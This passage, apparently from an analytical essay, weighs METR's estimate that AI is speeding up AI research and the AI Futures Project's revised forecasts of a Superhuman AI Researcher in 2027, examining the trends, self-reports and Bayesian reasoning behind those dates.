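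If OpenAI's revenue were 80 and Anthropic's were 20, and they grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the total would grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth had sped up. The best score in the field can also start rising faster when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly. METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic only with its own earlier results.

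Naam objects that agents' time horizons on real work are 33 to 41 times shorter than such indices imply. If so, a faster rise in index scores might reflect little improvement in useful work.

However, the gap he found is a difference in level, while METR's claim is about growth. If agents' real tasks were 33 times shorter than expected a year ago and still are, real work has sped up as much as the index. The objection would be stronger if the gap were widening. For example, if the index implied that task lengths had doubled four times in a year while the gap grew from 20 times to 33 times, the length of real tasks would have doubled 3.3 times, and an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

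Naam would need figures from several dates to show that this has happened. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. This suggests that real work has improved too, though changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. METR accepts that its estimate could be too high because the index focuses on checkable tasks, but says the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, which would make the estimate too low.

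### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report influenced them more than any other source.

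They reached these dates partly by extending several trends:

| Method | Expected date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Claude's share of Anthropic's research keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per index point keeps increasing | July or December 2027 |
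| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | during 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that AI's research taste improves at the same rate as its general ability. It is cautious in one respect, because it assumes no further acceleration. But the faster recent rate comes from tests with clear answers, and research taste is hard to test. OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than AI at picking promising directions.

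The forecast from labour uplift relies on what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues recognise that these reports may be too high, and the rise in them is probably exaggerated too. But they suspect that uplift will grow faster than exponentially once AI starts to automate whole areas of work.

Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the research rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in early 2028, while a logistic curve, which rises fastest in the middle, reaches 99% around June 2027. Neither date would mark the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a person still supervises the tasks Claude "leads", and the last few per cent may include the hardest decisions.

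For the method based on index points, Lifland and colleagues argue that each new point must recently have been adding more to research productivity than the last, and they extend that increase in a straight line. They get December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until 12 months ago. The second assumption gives an earlier date because the same rise then took place in less time. A trend in the growth of a growth rate is very sensitive to errors in such assumptions.

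Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep speeding up its own improvement without more chips. This assumption is one of the main things economists disagree about.

The last method, which keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, treats that figure as if METR had observed it exactly. Suppose instead that METR would have reported what it did with a probability of 60% if AI's true contribution was at least 1.7, and 10% if it was lower. Someone who began with the model's 4% should then move to

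$$\frac{0.04\times0.6}{0.04\times0.6+0.96\times0.1}=20\%$$

and would still think it more likely that the true contribution was below 1.7. The 60% and 10% are only illustrative. But a forecaster who moves all the way to 1.7 is relying on a further judgement, that the model's 4% was itself unreasonable. Lifland and colleagues do think the model was wrong, though they describe their analysis of the reasons as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

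The agreement among the methods is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the new evidence comes from Anthropic, through either METR's assessment or the company's own statements. If Anthropic's pace before late 2025 was unusually slow, or if its staff overrate their productivity, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The case for shorter timelines can hold even if some of its steps are wrong. Even if AI speeds up progress only 1.3-fold, that speedup comes from models that were not available at the start of the year, and METR saw no obstacle to further gains. A forecaster who expected almost no acceleration before the 2030s should change her mind. But predicting that an AI will surpass human researchers in 2027 specifically requires much more confidence in one company's recent trend than METR expressed.

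thezvi made only small changes to his timelines, because he thought statements from inside the companies had already pointed to an acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite its limits, but stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### Early evidence on "three to five times"

METR's players compared 200-hour agents with the agents of February 2026. Anthropic's staff compared their output with working without AI, and reported a fourfold gain in March and a 12-fold gain in October. By their own account, they were therefore getting three times as much done in October as with the agents of early spring, which is already the lower end of the players' range.

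The two estimates probably share a bias, because both rely on people's impressions of how much they got done and are likely to include work that nobody would have attempted without AI. In the earlier example with documents and code changes, such impressions rose from 4 to 12 while the value of the work rose 1.8-fold. METR's pilot study, which timed people instead of asking them, also found a 1.8-fold speed-up between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Both figures are rough and their match is a coincidence, but both suggest that the gain by autumn was real and smaller than staff believed.

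It is also unclear how capable the agents behind the gain were, because METR has published no reliable time horizon for the internal model that Anthropic's staff were using in October. If the horizon was about 50 hours, a true threefold gain would exceed the 1.7 to 2.3 times that Kwa's formula predicts. If it was already 200 hours, the same gain would fit the players' lowest estimate. The early evidence therefore makes a threefold gain look plausible for 2027, but doesn't yet support a fivefold one.

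The rules of the exercise also kept the rest of the world as it was in February 2026, but the real world has changed since then. Kwa feared that by late 2027 models would appear too fast for METR to stay informed about them. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and training dates reported by The Indian Express suggest that Anthropic completed two more models in that time.
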